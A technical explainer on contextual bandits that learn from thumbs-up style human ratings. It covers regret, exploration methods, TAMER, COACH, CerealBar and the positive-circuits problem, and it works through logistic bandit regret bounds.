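# Contextual bandits for learning from binary human feedback: turning ratings into reward, and how well the design holds up

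## The learning problem: one action, one rating, one reward

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a system repeatedly observes a situation, picks one of the available actions, and receives a reward for that action only. The framework ignores any effect the action has on later situations. Researchers have used it to choose news headlines for website visitors, advertisements for web pages, and treatments for patients. They also use it to train AI systems from human ratings. A person watches what the system does and presses "good" or "bad", and training makes the approved actions more likely.

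The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In the simplest version of the problem, the multi-armed bandit, a gambler faces several machines that look identical but pay out differently (Slivkins, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2019). In a contextual bandit, the gambler sees relevant information before choosing.

### Three replies and a button

For example, a customer types "I can't log in" to the assistant on a company's help page. The assistant has three possible replies: reply A is a link to a help article, reply B is a set of steps for resetting the password, and reply C is a request for more detail. A thumbs-up button appears under the reply.

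The *context*, x, is the customer's message and anything else the assistant has on record about the customer. The *action*, a, is the assistant's reply. The *reward*, r, is 1 if the customer presses the button and 0 otherwise. The press is a *rating*, a person's judgement, while the reward is the number that a designer computes from ratings and uses in training. Here the two are almost the same, but they differ when a person rates a long string of actions and somebody has to decide which action each press applies to.

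A *policy*, π(a | x), is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action a in a given context x. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters, θ. Before training, an assistant might answer "I can't log in" with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

Now suppose that customers who send this message would approve of A 50% of the time, of B 75% and of C 20%. The designer does not know these figures. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, write such an average as f\*(x, a), the expected reward of action a in context x, and define the best policy as the one that picks the action with the highest f\* in every context. *Regret* is the total reward lost, over all T steps, compared with that policy:

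$$\text{Reg} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \max_{a} f^{*}(x_t, a) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_t}\big[f^{*}(x_t, a)\big] \Big)$$

The fresh assistant gets an average of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.515 thumbs-up per customer. Always giving B would get 0.75. The regret is therefore 0.235 per customer, or 235 lost thumbs-up over a thousand customers with the same complaint. For a different message, the best reply may be C, and regret would then be measured against C.

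Regret is a relative measure, and Hardt and Recht warn in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) that a small regret against a poor comparison policy may be worth little. If all three replies were useless, an assistant could have zero regret without helping anyone.

### What the button leaves out

When a customer receives reply A, the learner sees whether they pressed the button but not how they would have responded to B or C. This is *bandit feedback*, which the dissertation *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats as the feature that separates bandit problems from supervised learning. Slivkins contrasts it with full feedback, where the learner can look up the reward of every option afterwards. For example, an investor who buys one stock in the morning can check in the evening how all the others did.

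Bandit feedback makes *exploration* necessary. Exploration means taking actions other than the one currently believed best in order to learn about them. Consider a greedy assistant that tries each reply once and from then on always gives the reply with the highest average reward so far. With probability 0.25, the single trial of B gets no press. With probability 0.6, at least one of the other two replies gets a press on its own trial. When both happen, B's average is zero and at least one other reply's average always stays above zero, so the assistant never gives B again. The assistant therefore has a 15% chance of permanently discarding the best reply after a single trial. Foster and Rakhlin build a two-action case in which the same greedy rule gets stuck one time in four, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of steps. They trace the failure to the missing feedback. If every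 customer rated all three replies, the greedy rule would work.

Each customer who gets reply C so that the system can learn would probably have preferred B. *Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Supervised Learning Guarantees* (2010) shows that, to compete with any given set of policies at the same accuracy and confidence, a learner with bandit feedback needs about K times as much experience as in supervised learning, where K is the number of actions. That is manageable for three replies, but for a chatbot that composes free text, K is so large that the bound alone would be of no practical use. Learning in such cases relies on similarity between actions, so that a rating of one is evidence about others like it. For linear reward models, Foster and Rakhlin give a regret bound in which the number of features replaces the number of actions.

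In supervised learning, an expert marks B as the right answer, so the system also learns that A and C are wrong. In full reinforcement learning, an action's value includes the rewards it leads to later, so a reply that gets no thumbs-up now may still be right if it earns three later in the conversation. *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2011) places the contextual bandit halfway between the two. The system still has to explore, but it doesn't face the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out which of several earlier actions led to a result.

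In pairwise comparison, a rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, use both comparisons and thumbs to train Meta's social chatbots, and their formulas show the difference well. From the comparisons they fit a scoring model r by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where y_c is the reply the rater chose, y_r the one the rater rejected, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a pair of bad replies still produces a winner. The thumbs-up they handle as a yes-or-no event, with a classifier that predicts from one context and one reply whether the user will press it. A comparison thus orders two replies without saying whether either was any good, while a thumb gives a verdict on one reply and leaves the alternative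 unexamined. Nie and colleagues gave the comparisons the leading role. They could control the quality of data from trained annotators, whereas signals from ordinary users stayed noisy "despite extensive filtering".

### Maximising the immediate reward

The training objective for a contextual bandit is short:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x;\, \theta)}\,[\,r\,]$$

In words: find the parameters for which the policy's next action earns the most reward on average. Reinforcement learning in general has a longer target, the discounted sum of all rewards from now on,

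$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of γ = 0.99, at which a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 today. At γ = 0 every term but the first vanishes and the agent is, in Murphy's phrase, "completely myopic". A contextual bandit is reinforcement learning with a discount factor of zero.

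There are two reasons a design might ignore later rewards, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that actions have no influence on later contexts, which is how Murphy defines a contextual bandit. The help page comes close to this if each customer asks one question and leaves, and in that case ignoring later rewards loses nothing. The second is that a designer wants simpler training and accepts an approximation to get it, setting γ to zero even though actions do affect later contexts.

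### CerealBar

Suhr and Artzi (2022) took the second way in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, published in its final form in 2023. They used CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower move around a shared three-dimensional world and collect cards. The pair earns a point for each set of three cards with different colours, shapes and numbers. The leader plans, moves and types instructions in ordinary English, and the follower carries them out. An earlier study, *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021), had the system write the instructions and learn, also as a contextual bandit, from watching how people followed them. Suhr and Artzi had a human lead and the agent follow.

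The agent has five actions: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right, and stop, which ends the instruction. Its context is the leader's current instruction and an observation, which consists of a partial view of the world from its position and a record of its path so far. The agent samples an action from its policy, executes it, and repeats with a new observation until it samples "stop". An instruction that takes ten steps is therefore ten consecutive bandit problems, with ten contexts, ten actions and up to ten rewards. These problems are not independent, since a step forward changes the agent's next observation. Suhr and Artzi ignored that link in the training objective, mainly because games with people are expensive and bandit methods need fewer of them.

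While the follower moves, the leader can press a positive or a negative button at any moment, and any number of presses can fall between two of the follower's steps. The leader also has a "reboot" button for executions that have gone badly wrong. It halts the follower, adds one negative rating to the end of the stream and clears any instructions still queued. Suhr and Artzi asked leaders to use it sparingly, when they expected a mistake that would be hard to repair.

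The leaders were crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 108 of whom passed a tutorial and a quiz. They earned a bonus for every point, so a more competent follower meant more pay, and they knew that their instructions and ratings would train later versions of the agent. A better-paid expert group was open only to workers who gave feedback on more than 75% of their instructions. These are about the most attentive raters a designer could hope for, and users of a public chatbot have less reason to give careful feedback.

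The work proceeds in *rounds*. Before the first one, Suhr and Artzi trained an initial policy on 8,790 instructions from 456 games between two humans, and gave every action of the human followers a reward of +1. Each round then has the same steps:

1. Deploy the current policy, with its parameters frozen, for a fixed number of games. Log each instruction, observation and action, the moment the leader saw the action begin, and the moment of every button press.
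2. Convert the presses into rewards, matching them to actions by their timing. The result is a set of training examples, each with an instruction, an observation, an action and a reward. One instruction may yield many examples or none.
3. Discard the old parameters and train a new network from scratch on everything so far: the human demonstrations and the examples from every round. Deploy the new policy in the next round.

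The policy stays fixed within a round, so a leader who presses the negative button ten times in one game sees no improvement in that game. The presses take effect only after retraining. The advantage is that all the ratings from one round concern a single known policy. By the fifth round, though, most of the rated actions in the training set come from policies no longer in use, and the training step has to correct for that.

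### Why a person is not a reward function

Unlike the reward a programmer can write for a video game, a leader's button presses don't come at every step, arrive after a delay, and don't follow the same rule over time.

Ratings come late. The leader needs a moment to see what the follower is doing and react, and by then the follower may have begun its next action. Some delays are longer because the leader waits to judge an action. After seeing the follower turn left, for example, the leader may wait several steps to find out where it is heading before pressing the negative button. The negative rating is then applied to a harmless step forward, although the mistake was the turn.

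Ratings are also often missing. CerealBar leaders rate only when they choose to, and they play under time pressure. On chat platforms, explicit ratings can be even rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a method that trains on the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. It calls this signal "inherently sparse" but uses it partly because a large service still collects enough hearts. A missing rating is hard to interpret. On the help page above, no press meant a reward of 0, so a customer who solved the problem and closed the window counted the same as one who gave up. Suhr and Artzi instead create no training example for an action if they can't attach a rating to it.

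The people giving the ratings also change. Leaders learn what the follower handles well and adjust what they ask for and how they phrase it, which is called *user adaptation*. In CerealBar, they drifted towards instructions that name a single card. A rise in the agent's success from one round to the next can therefore come from a better policy, easier instructions, or both. Bandit theory covers part of this change. Foster and Rakhlin allow contexts to arrive in any order, even in response to the learner's earlier actions, but they assume that the distribution of rewards for a given action in a given context stays fixed. Their assumptions still hold if a leader starts giving easier instructions, but not if the leader becomes stricter or more forgiving about the same left turn.

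## Deciding whether a rating can be treated as an immediate reward

When a CerealBar leader presses "good" just after the follower turns left, training with a discount factor of zero raises only the probability of turning left in that context. Whether this update is right depends on what the leader meant by pressing "good".

### What "good" can mean

Suppose an owner is teaching a dog to reach its bowl without trampling the flower bed. From the back door, the dog can go through the flowers, take a long path around them, or take a short path. The owner would score the whole walk 2 if the dog went through the flowers, 6 if it took the long path, and 9 if it took the short one. The dog sets off along the long path, and after one step the owner says "good".

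The owner may be rating that step alone, in which case "good" stands for a *reward*, R(x, a), which is what the step is worth by itself. The steps before the bowl achieve nothing by themselves, so an owner who rated this way would stay silent until the dog reached it.

The owner may instead be judging the step by what it leads to. In reinforcement learning, this is the *action value*, Q^π(x, a), which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in context x and then follows its policy π. If the dog keeps to the path it has chosen, the step has an action value of 6.

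Or the owner may be comparing the step with what this dog usually does. The *value* of a context, V^π(x), is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the agent picks each action. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

$$V^{\pi}(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, Q^{\pi}(x, a), \qquad A^{\pi}(x, a) = Q^{\pi}(x, a) - V^{\pi}(x)$$

The advantage is how much better an action is than the agent's normal behaviour in that context. For a dog that has always gone through the flowers, V is 2 and the long path has an advantage of +4, but for a dog that always takes the short path, V is 9 and the long path has an advantage of −3.

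A contextual bandit learner favours the action with the highest expected rating. If ratings are single-step rewards, this is right only when actions don't affect later contexts. If they are long-run values, the rater has already accounted for future rewards, and a learner that added up future ratings would double-count those rewards. If they are advantages (Q − V), the highest-rated action still has the highest Q, because V is the same for every action in a given context, but the ratings become outdated as soon as the policy changes.

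The difference between value and advantage matters even more with only two buttons. If the owner rates by value and calls anything above 5 "good", both paths earn praise and the learner can't tell which is better. An owner who rates by advantage will start scolding the dog for taking the long path once it knows the short one.

### TAMER: predict the rating and act on it

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, lets people train an agent without programming it. The trainer can rate each of the agent's actions as positive or negative, and an unrated action produces no training example. Ordinary supervised learning then fits a function that predicts the trainer's rating from the situation and the action, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted rating.

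TAMER uses a discount factor of zero, so it is effectively a contextual bandit method, although it does no deliberate exploration. Knox and Stone justified the zero by assuming that the trainer already considers each action's long-term effects, which means that a rating of "good" reflects the action's long-term value. They also knew that trainers' standards rise as the agent improves, and recommended learning methods that give recent ratings more weight.

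TAMER was tested on Tetris, where the player fits falling blocks into complete lines. By their third game, TAMER agents cleared about 66 lines on average. An earlier learning program cleared 5 in its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Human ratings gave TAMER a very fast start, but programs that learned from the game alone eventually played far better. They played at random for their first hundred games or more, but one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, while TAMER's best stayed at 66.

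A later version, Deep TAMER, handled harder inputs better. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes how Warnell and colleagues replaced the simple prediction function with a deep neural network. Deep TAMER outperformed human experts at the Atari game Bowling within 15 minutes of training, but other researchers found that it struggled in more complex three-dimensional environments.

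### Positive circuits

People praise generously, which is a problem if an agent adds up predicted ratings over time the way ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards. When Thomaz and Breazeal had 18 people train an agent, 16 gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, report that figure and add 46 trainers from their own earlier experiments. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative ratings, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, and the other gave equal amounts.

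Now put an agent one cell away from its goal. If it steps into the goal, the delighted trainer presses "good" five times, for a total of +5, and the *episode* (one attempt at the task) ends. If it steps away, it gets +1, and if it then steps back, it gets another +1. It can repeat this two-step loop for ever. The loop is worth

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

and the goal is worth 5, because nothing follows it.

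| Discount factor γ | Value of looping for ever | Value of entering the goal | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | finishes |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 5 | finishes |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | loops |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | loops |
| 1 | unlimited | 5 | loops |

The agent loops whenever γ is above 0.8, and at γ = 1 no finite amount of praise at the goal will stop it. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the *positive circuits* problem. Ignoring the future removes the problem, because at γ = 0 the agent enters the goal for a reward of 5 instead of taking another step for 1. The trainer still has to reward the step into the goal more than the others, however. If every step earns +1, including that one, an agent with γ = 0 has no reason to finish either.

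The evidence that this happens with real raters comes from two experiments, each of which addresses a limitation of the other. One used mountain car, a standard problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone took the ratings of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents, fitted a fixed model to each person's ratings, and let a new agent learn from each model at various discount factors (γ). All 19 agents performed as badly as the task allowed at γ = 1, as did 18 at γ = 0.99. Yet all 19 collected more predicted praise per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. But these people had trained agents that ignored future reward, and they might have given different ratings to agents that took it into account.

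In the other experiment, 42 people each trained a live agent to cross a grid of 30 cells. The experimenters assigned each person one of the five discount factors in the table above. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was statistically significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not, with only eight to ten people in each group. Trainers adapted, and most of those with agents at 0.99 or above ended up giving more criticism than praise. One trainer, whose agent had γ = 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 sets of ratings still contained at least one loop whose ratings added up to a positive total.

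### What an agent loses by ignoring the future

The designer can also stop the looping by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reaches the goal, so that it can keep collecting ratings. In the 30-cell grid, the shortest route takes 19 steps. An agent that earns +1 for each of the first 18 steps and +5 for the last averages 23/19, or about 1.21 per step, which is more than the 1 per step it would earn by looping.

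Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with this change and about 20 people per group. Agents with γ = 0.99 now did at least as well as those with γ = 0, and they coped better with changes to the task. The experimenters tested agents that had mastered the task by blocking their usual route just short of the goal. Of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99, 9 found another way, while none of those with γ below 0.9 did. When the experimenters started agents from each of ten cells off the usual route, 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten.

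The best argument against treating a rating as an immediate reward is that the trainer can teach the learner which actions to take but not what goal to reach. The trainer therefore has to rate actions in each new situation, or at least in situations that look similar.

The grid had only 30 cells, however, so the far-sighted agents could recalculate the value of every cell about 40 times per step. In a larger task, an agent has to concentrate its calculations on places near its current position. When Knox and Stone imposed that limit in the same grid, the average number of steps before the agent first reached the goal rose from 93 to 272. They suspect that praise inflates the value of places the agent has already visited, so it keeps returning to them. In a version with a pit near the start and an episode that ended at the goal, agents with limited planning did better than those with full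 planning, probably because they were worse at finding the loops.

The resulting advice was to ignore future reward in current applications and to treat far-sighted learning from ratings as a research problem. Poole and Lee still saw a need to investigate whether the remedy of sending the learner back to the start would work in more complex environments.

### COACH: the rating as an advantage

TAMER's prediction function has no input for how the agent usually behaves, so it predicts the same rating for a step whatever the agent did before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog. Mechanical Turk workers had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They rated every step on a slider from −50 to +50, labelled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

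The dog's behaviour was in fact scripted. On its first two walks it was either "bad" (straight through the green), "alright" (the long way round) or "good" (the shortest permitted route), depending on the group. On the third walk every dog took the long way round. The experimenters then compared the ratings for the first step of that third walk, which was identical in all three groups:

| First two walks | Mean rating of the same step |
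| --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Individual ratings varied widely, and the mean in the "bad" group was barely distinguishable from zero. That group differed much more clearly from each of the others (p < 0.01). Whether people praised or criticised a mediocre step depended on whether it was an improvement.

The advantage has this property, as the two dogs in the garden show. An action's advantage also shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, which would explain why trainers praise less as training goes on, although they may just get tired. But a dog that repeats its usual "alright" behaviour has an advantage of about zero, and people gave it a mean rating of −18.3, lower than the mean for a "good" dog that had got worse. So the experiment is strong evidence that ratings depend on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that they equal its advantage.

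MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, on the assumption that they do. The starting point is a standard result about policy gradients, the training rules that raise the probability of rewarded actions. Let ρ be the total discounted reward a policy can expect, and d^π(x) how often the policy visits context x. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho = \sum_x d^{\pi}(x) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid x)\, Q^{\pi}(x, a)$$

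Subtracting V^π(x) from Q^π(x, a) changes nothing here. The probabilities of the actions always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and any quantity that is the same for every action drops out. The advantage can therefore stand in for Q. Many reinforcement learning systems train a second component, the "critic", to estimate it. COACH has no such component and puts the person's rating f in its place:

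$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

where α sets the size of the update. In this basic form, it is exactly the update a contextual bandit learner makes when f is its reward. So if people rate by advantage, a learner with a discount factor of zero still improves the long-run result, although it never adds up a future reward.

A rating that reflects advantage can be treated as an immediate reward only if the advantage is the current policy's. Suhr and Artzi's agent retrains on ratings from every earlier round. A "good" given to a weak first-round agent may have meant "better than usual". By the fifth round the same step might deserve a "bad", but the old rating stays in the training set as a positive reward.

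MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. One of the researchers trained it, so this shows what a skilled trainer can do but doesn't test how ordinary users would do. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn the two that combined earlier lessons.

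TAMER also caused a robot to unlearn a behavior that the trainer had just rewarded. The trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still in front of a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, and it drove off. One press was a much smaller reward than TAMER had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying fell below the one for moving. Under COACH, any positive rating makes the action more likely. A design that gives every approved action the same +1 would avoid this failure under either method.

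### If the designer doesn't know how people rate

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, looked for one learner that would cope with several kinds of rater. Their variant, E-COACH, differs from the basic update in two ways. It credits each rating to every earlier step in the episode as well as the latest, and it multiplies a rating given at step t by γ^t, so later ratings count for less. They proved that it converges under three kinds of feedback:

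- **Reward feedback:** the rating is the immediate reward for the step.
- **Policy feedback:** the rating is 1 if the step is what the trainer would have done and 0 otherwise.
- **Advantage feedback:** the rating is the step's advantage under the current policy.

"Converges" here means that training settles at a local optimum or a saddle point, which may not be the best policy. The proofs also assume a perfectly consistent rater.

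Crediting earlier steps lets E-COACH learn from reward feedback, because each step then gets credit for the rewards it leads to. It also means E-COACH is no longer a contextual bandit method. With advantage feedback, the extra credit makes no difference on average, because the advantages of later steps average to zero.

The original COACH ignores the discount factor γ in its updates, so it behaves as if γ were 1. Shah and colleagues give an example with five states in which going right gives a reward of 10 almost at once, while going left gives about 14 in total, most of it later. Going right is better when γ is below about 0.6, but COACH would still go left. In their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, TAMER did well with policy feedback, did badly with reward feedback, and had difficulty with advantage feedback, while E-COACH handled all three.

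The proof for policy feedback assumes that the agent can keep earning 1s forever by acting correctly, so it doesn't cover tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. In such a task, an agent one step from the goal can earn 1 by finishing, or it can keep alternating between a wrong step (0) and a right step back (1), which is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99. This is another positive circuit, even though the trainer has never praised a wrong step. A learner with γ = 0 compares only the immediate rewards, 1 and 0, so it finishes.

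MacGlashan and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both draw on experiments by Ho and colleagues on how people teach with praise and punishment. Ho and colleagues concluded that people use praise and punishment to communicate what the learner should do, not as reward for the learner to accumulate. Single-step reward was not a typical choice. When a learner does try to accumulate the ratings as reward, they often turn out to contain positive circuits, which are loops of actions that earn net positive reward on each pass. The finding that people use ratings to communicate favours the bandit treatment, at least for raters who are trying to teach, because "good" is then a message about the action just taken and doesn't need to be summed over time.

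### Suhr and Artzi's case for the bandit

Suhr and Artzi gave more practical reasons for using bandit methods. Games with people cost an average of $2.91 each, and bandit methods should need fewer of them. They based that claim on existing theory rather than measuring it themselves. They also worried that more complex methods make assumptions about the ratings and the interaction that real leaders would break.

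Their other reason was stability. For a human demonstration, which has a reward of +1, the gradient is ∇ log π(a | x), as in supervised learning. For a rated action, this gradient is multiplied by the reward and by a weight that corrects for changes in the policy. Training therefore behaves much like supervised learning, which is more predictable than reinforcement learning with long-term rewards.

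CerealBar also has the structure that produces positive circuits. An agent that chooses "stop" receives no more ratings for that instruction, and leaders in the first round of the main experiment praised 44.9% of actions and criticised 10.1%. If ratings continued at that rate, walking forever would have a discounted return of about 35 at γ = 0.99, whereas stopping would return at most 1. A real leader would soon lose patience and press the reboot button, but an agent trained on logged ratings would have few examples of that.

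Suhr and Artzi compared five designs, all of which ignored future rewards, so their results don't show that zero is the best discount factor for CerealBar. They left more complex reinforcement learning to future work.

### Where the treatment fails

Some harm appears only after the rating. Suppose the help-page assistant tells a locked-out customer to switch off two-step login. The customer gets in, presses thumbs-up, and loses the account to a thief a month later. The bandit learner will give that advice more often. A higher discount factor would not help, because the theft never enters the log. The designer needs another measurement, such as whether the account is still secure after a month.

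Other steps are good only as part of a plan. A CerealBar follower may have to walk away from a card to get round a pond. A leader who can see the pond will probably approve, and the bandit treatment then works because the leader has done the planning. But if the leader judges by distance, they will press the negative button, and the follower will learn to walk into dead ends. Reply C on the help page, which asks for more detail, has the same problem. Only 20% of customers approve of it immediately, even if most of those who answer would get the right fix in the next message. A learner that counted later ratings could do better, but it is simpler to ask for the rating at the end of the conversation.

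Raters may also lack the information they would need to rate by value or advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a trainer would need access to the learner's policy to rate by advantage exactly. In practice, trainers estimate the policy by watching the learner, which a CerealBar leader can do over several games. A customer who sees a single reply doesn't know what the assistant usually says, so a thumbs-up there is probably closer to a reward for that reply, and the evidence from the virtual dog has little bearing on this case.

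### A test before training

A designer can check most of this on a small pilot set of rated episodes:

1. Find contexts in which the agent tried more than one action, and ask someone who knows how each episode ended which action was best. If that action usually has the highest average rating too, a discount factor of zero is safe, whatever the raters had in mind.
2. Where the ratings point to the wrong action, find out when the rater could first have known better. If it was before the episode ended, ask for ratings later or let later rewards count. If it was after the episode ended, add a measurement other than ratings.
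3. Before setting the discount factor above zero, search the ratings for loops with a positive total, and for any way to earn more by never finishing. If there are any, send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal, or keep the discount factor at zero.
4. Show raters the same step once after a run of poor behaviour and once after a run of good behaviour. If "good" turns into "bad", give ratings from old policies less weight or collect new ones.

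## Collecting ratings: which actions to try and what to record

A pilot set of rated episodes is useful only if the agent has tried different actions in the same context. A greedy agent may stop trying different actions after a few ratings.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, explain this failure with what they call a *decoy*, a false picture of the rewards that is correct about the action it favours. Suppose the help-page assistant's estimates are 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. B would actually earn 75%, but the assistant only gives A, which does earn 50%, so no rating contradicts the estimates. Slivkins and colleagues proved that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each action has some chance of getting stuck on it for ever. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that similar failures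 remain substantially likely even after many initial trials.

A greedy learner can do well if contexts vary enough. When customers' messages differ, the reply with the highest predicted reward changes from one customer to the next, so the assistant ends up trying all three replies. A greedy learner can also do well when many actions are nearly as good as the best. In experiments reported in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), the greedy rule settled on a good action while a more careful method was still exploring. This may apply to a chatbot with thousands of acceptable replies, but not to a CerealBar follower with only one correct turn.

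### Four ways to explore

Suppose the assistant has given reply A 200 times and earned 100 presses, and has given reply B five times and earned two. Its best estimates are 50% for A and 40% for B. Four common methods would choose the next reply as follows:

- *Sampling from the policy* takes each action with the probability that the policy gives it. CerealBar's follower does this. Exploration fades as training makes the policy more confident, whether or not the policy is right.
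- *Epsilon-greedy* picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise takes the current favourite. With three replies and ε = 0.1, A gets 93.3% of customers and B and C get 3.3% each. A reply that has failed a thousand times gets as many of these random trials as one that the assistant has barely tried.
- *Upper confidence bounds* (UCB) work out a range of plausible values for each action's expected reward and take the action whose range reaches highest. Here the 95% ranges are about 43% to 57% for A and 12% to 77% for B, so the assistant gives B. As B collects ratings, its range narrows and this advantage disappears.
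- *Thompson sampling* draws one value at random from the plausible values for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore picks each action as often as that action is likely to be the best, given the data so far. If it has no initial preference between A and B, it gives B about 35% of the time.

Sampling, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all choose actions with probabilities between 0 and 1, which later analysis can use. UCB always makes the same choice from the same data, so in a design like CerealBar's, where nothing changes within a round, it would give the same reply to every identical message until the next retraining.

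Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, tested some of these methods for choosing among eight German-to-English translation systems. They simulated user ratings on a five-point scale by comparing each translation with a reference. Across three kinds of text, random choice had an average regret of 23.3, epsilon-greedy 11.3 and UCB 10.8. LinUCB, a version of UCB that also uses features of the sentence, had 7.5, so using the context helped much more than switching from epsilon-greedy to UCB. Epsilon-greedy settled fastest, and plain UCB needed many more rounds. When they shuffled the three kinds of text together, LinUCB scored 46.9 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, while the best single system scored 34.2.

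### A model of binary ratings

To estimate how customers will respond to a reply it has rarely given, the assistant needs a model that connects one reply to another. The standard choice for binary ratings is the *logistic* model:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\theta \cdot x)}$$

Here x is a list of numerical features that describe the context and the action together, such as whether the message mentions a password and whether the reply contains a link. θ is a list of unknown weights, one for each feature, and is separate from the policy's parameters. The score θ·x is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, 1.1 means 75%, and −1.4 means 20%.

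The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Raising the score from 0 to 1 raises the chance of approval from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 7 to 8 only raises it from 99.91% to 99.97%. A designer therefore learns little about the weights from ratings of near-certain successes or failures. One rating provides p(1 − p) of information about the score, where p is the chance of approval. This is 0.25 at p = 50% and about 0.001 at p = 0.1%, so estimating the score equally well at 0.1% would take about 250 times as many ratings. The weights matter because they also determine approval in other contexts where the outcome is less certain.

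### What the regret bounds promise

A regret bound for a logistic bandit caps, with high probability, the total reward a given algorithm loses over T ratings. The main term usually grows with √T, so the average loss per rating shrinks as 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many ratings. By contrast, a learner stuck on a decoy keeps losing the same amount per rating.

The first bound, by Filippi and colleagues in 2010, was proportional to κd√T, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, and κ is 1 divided by the curve's smallest slope over the scores that the designer considers possible. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, point out that κ is about 1,000 when people click on one advertisement in a thousand. Their own algorithm, a form of UCB, has a bound of order

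$$d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^2$$

so κ no longer multiplies the term that grows with T. The second term can still be large. With ten features and κ = 1,000 it is 100,000, and the assistant can't lose more than one thumbs-up per customer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound guarantees nothing until well over 100,000 customers have used the page.

Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, found that a flat curve can help in the long run. The main term in their bound on lost reward is d√(T/κ\*), where κ\* is 1 divided by the slope at the best action, and they proved that this rate is the best possible. If the best reply earns 99% approval, the term is about a fifth of what it would be at 50%, because small errors in the score then reduce approval very little. A flat curve causes difficulty only in an early phase, when the system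 may try actions that almost always fail. These actions lose a lot of reward and provide little information, but the paper shows that this phase is short for most reasonable sets of actions.

Later work has made the algorithms more practical and the guarantees broader. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) made the bound much less sensitive to the size of the weights. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept the same long-run rate without storing or reprocessing old ratings. *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions* (Bae and Lee, 2026) reduced the main term's dependence on the number of features from d to √d for problems with a fixed number of actions. Earlier algorithms achieved this only by assuming that contexts vary in every direction. However, κ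 multiplies Bae and Lee's main term, so at κ = 1,000 that term is smaller than Faury and colleagues' only with more than a million features.

### Where human raters break the assumptions

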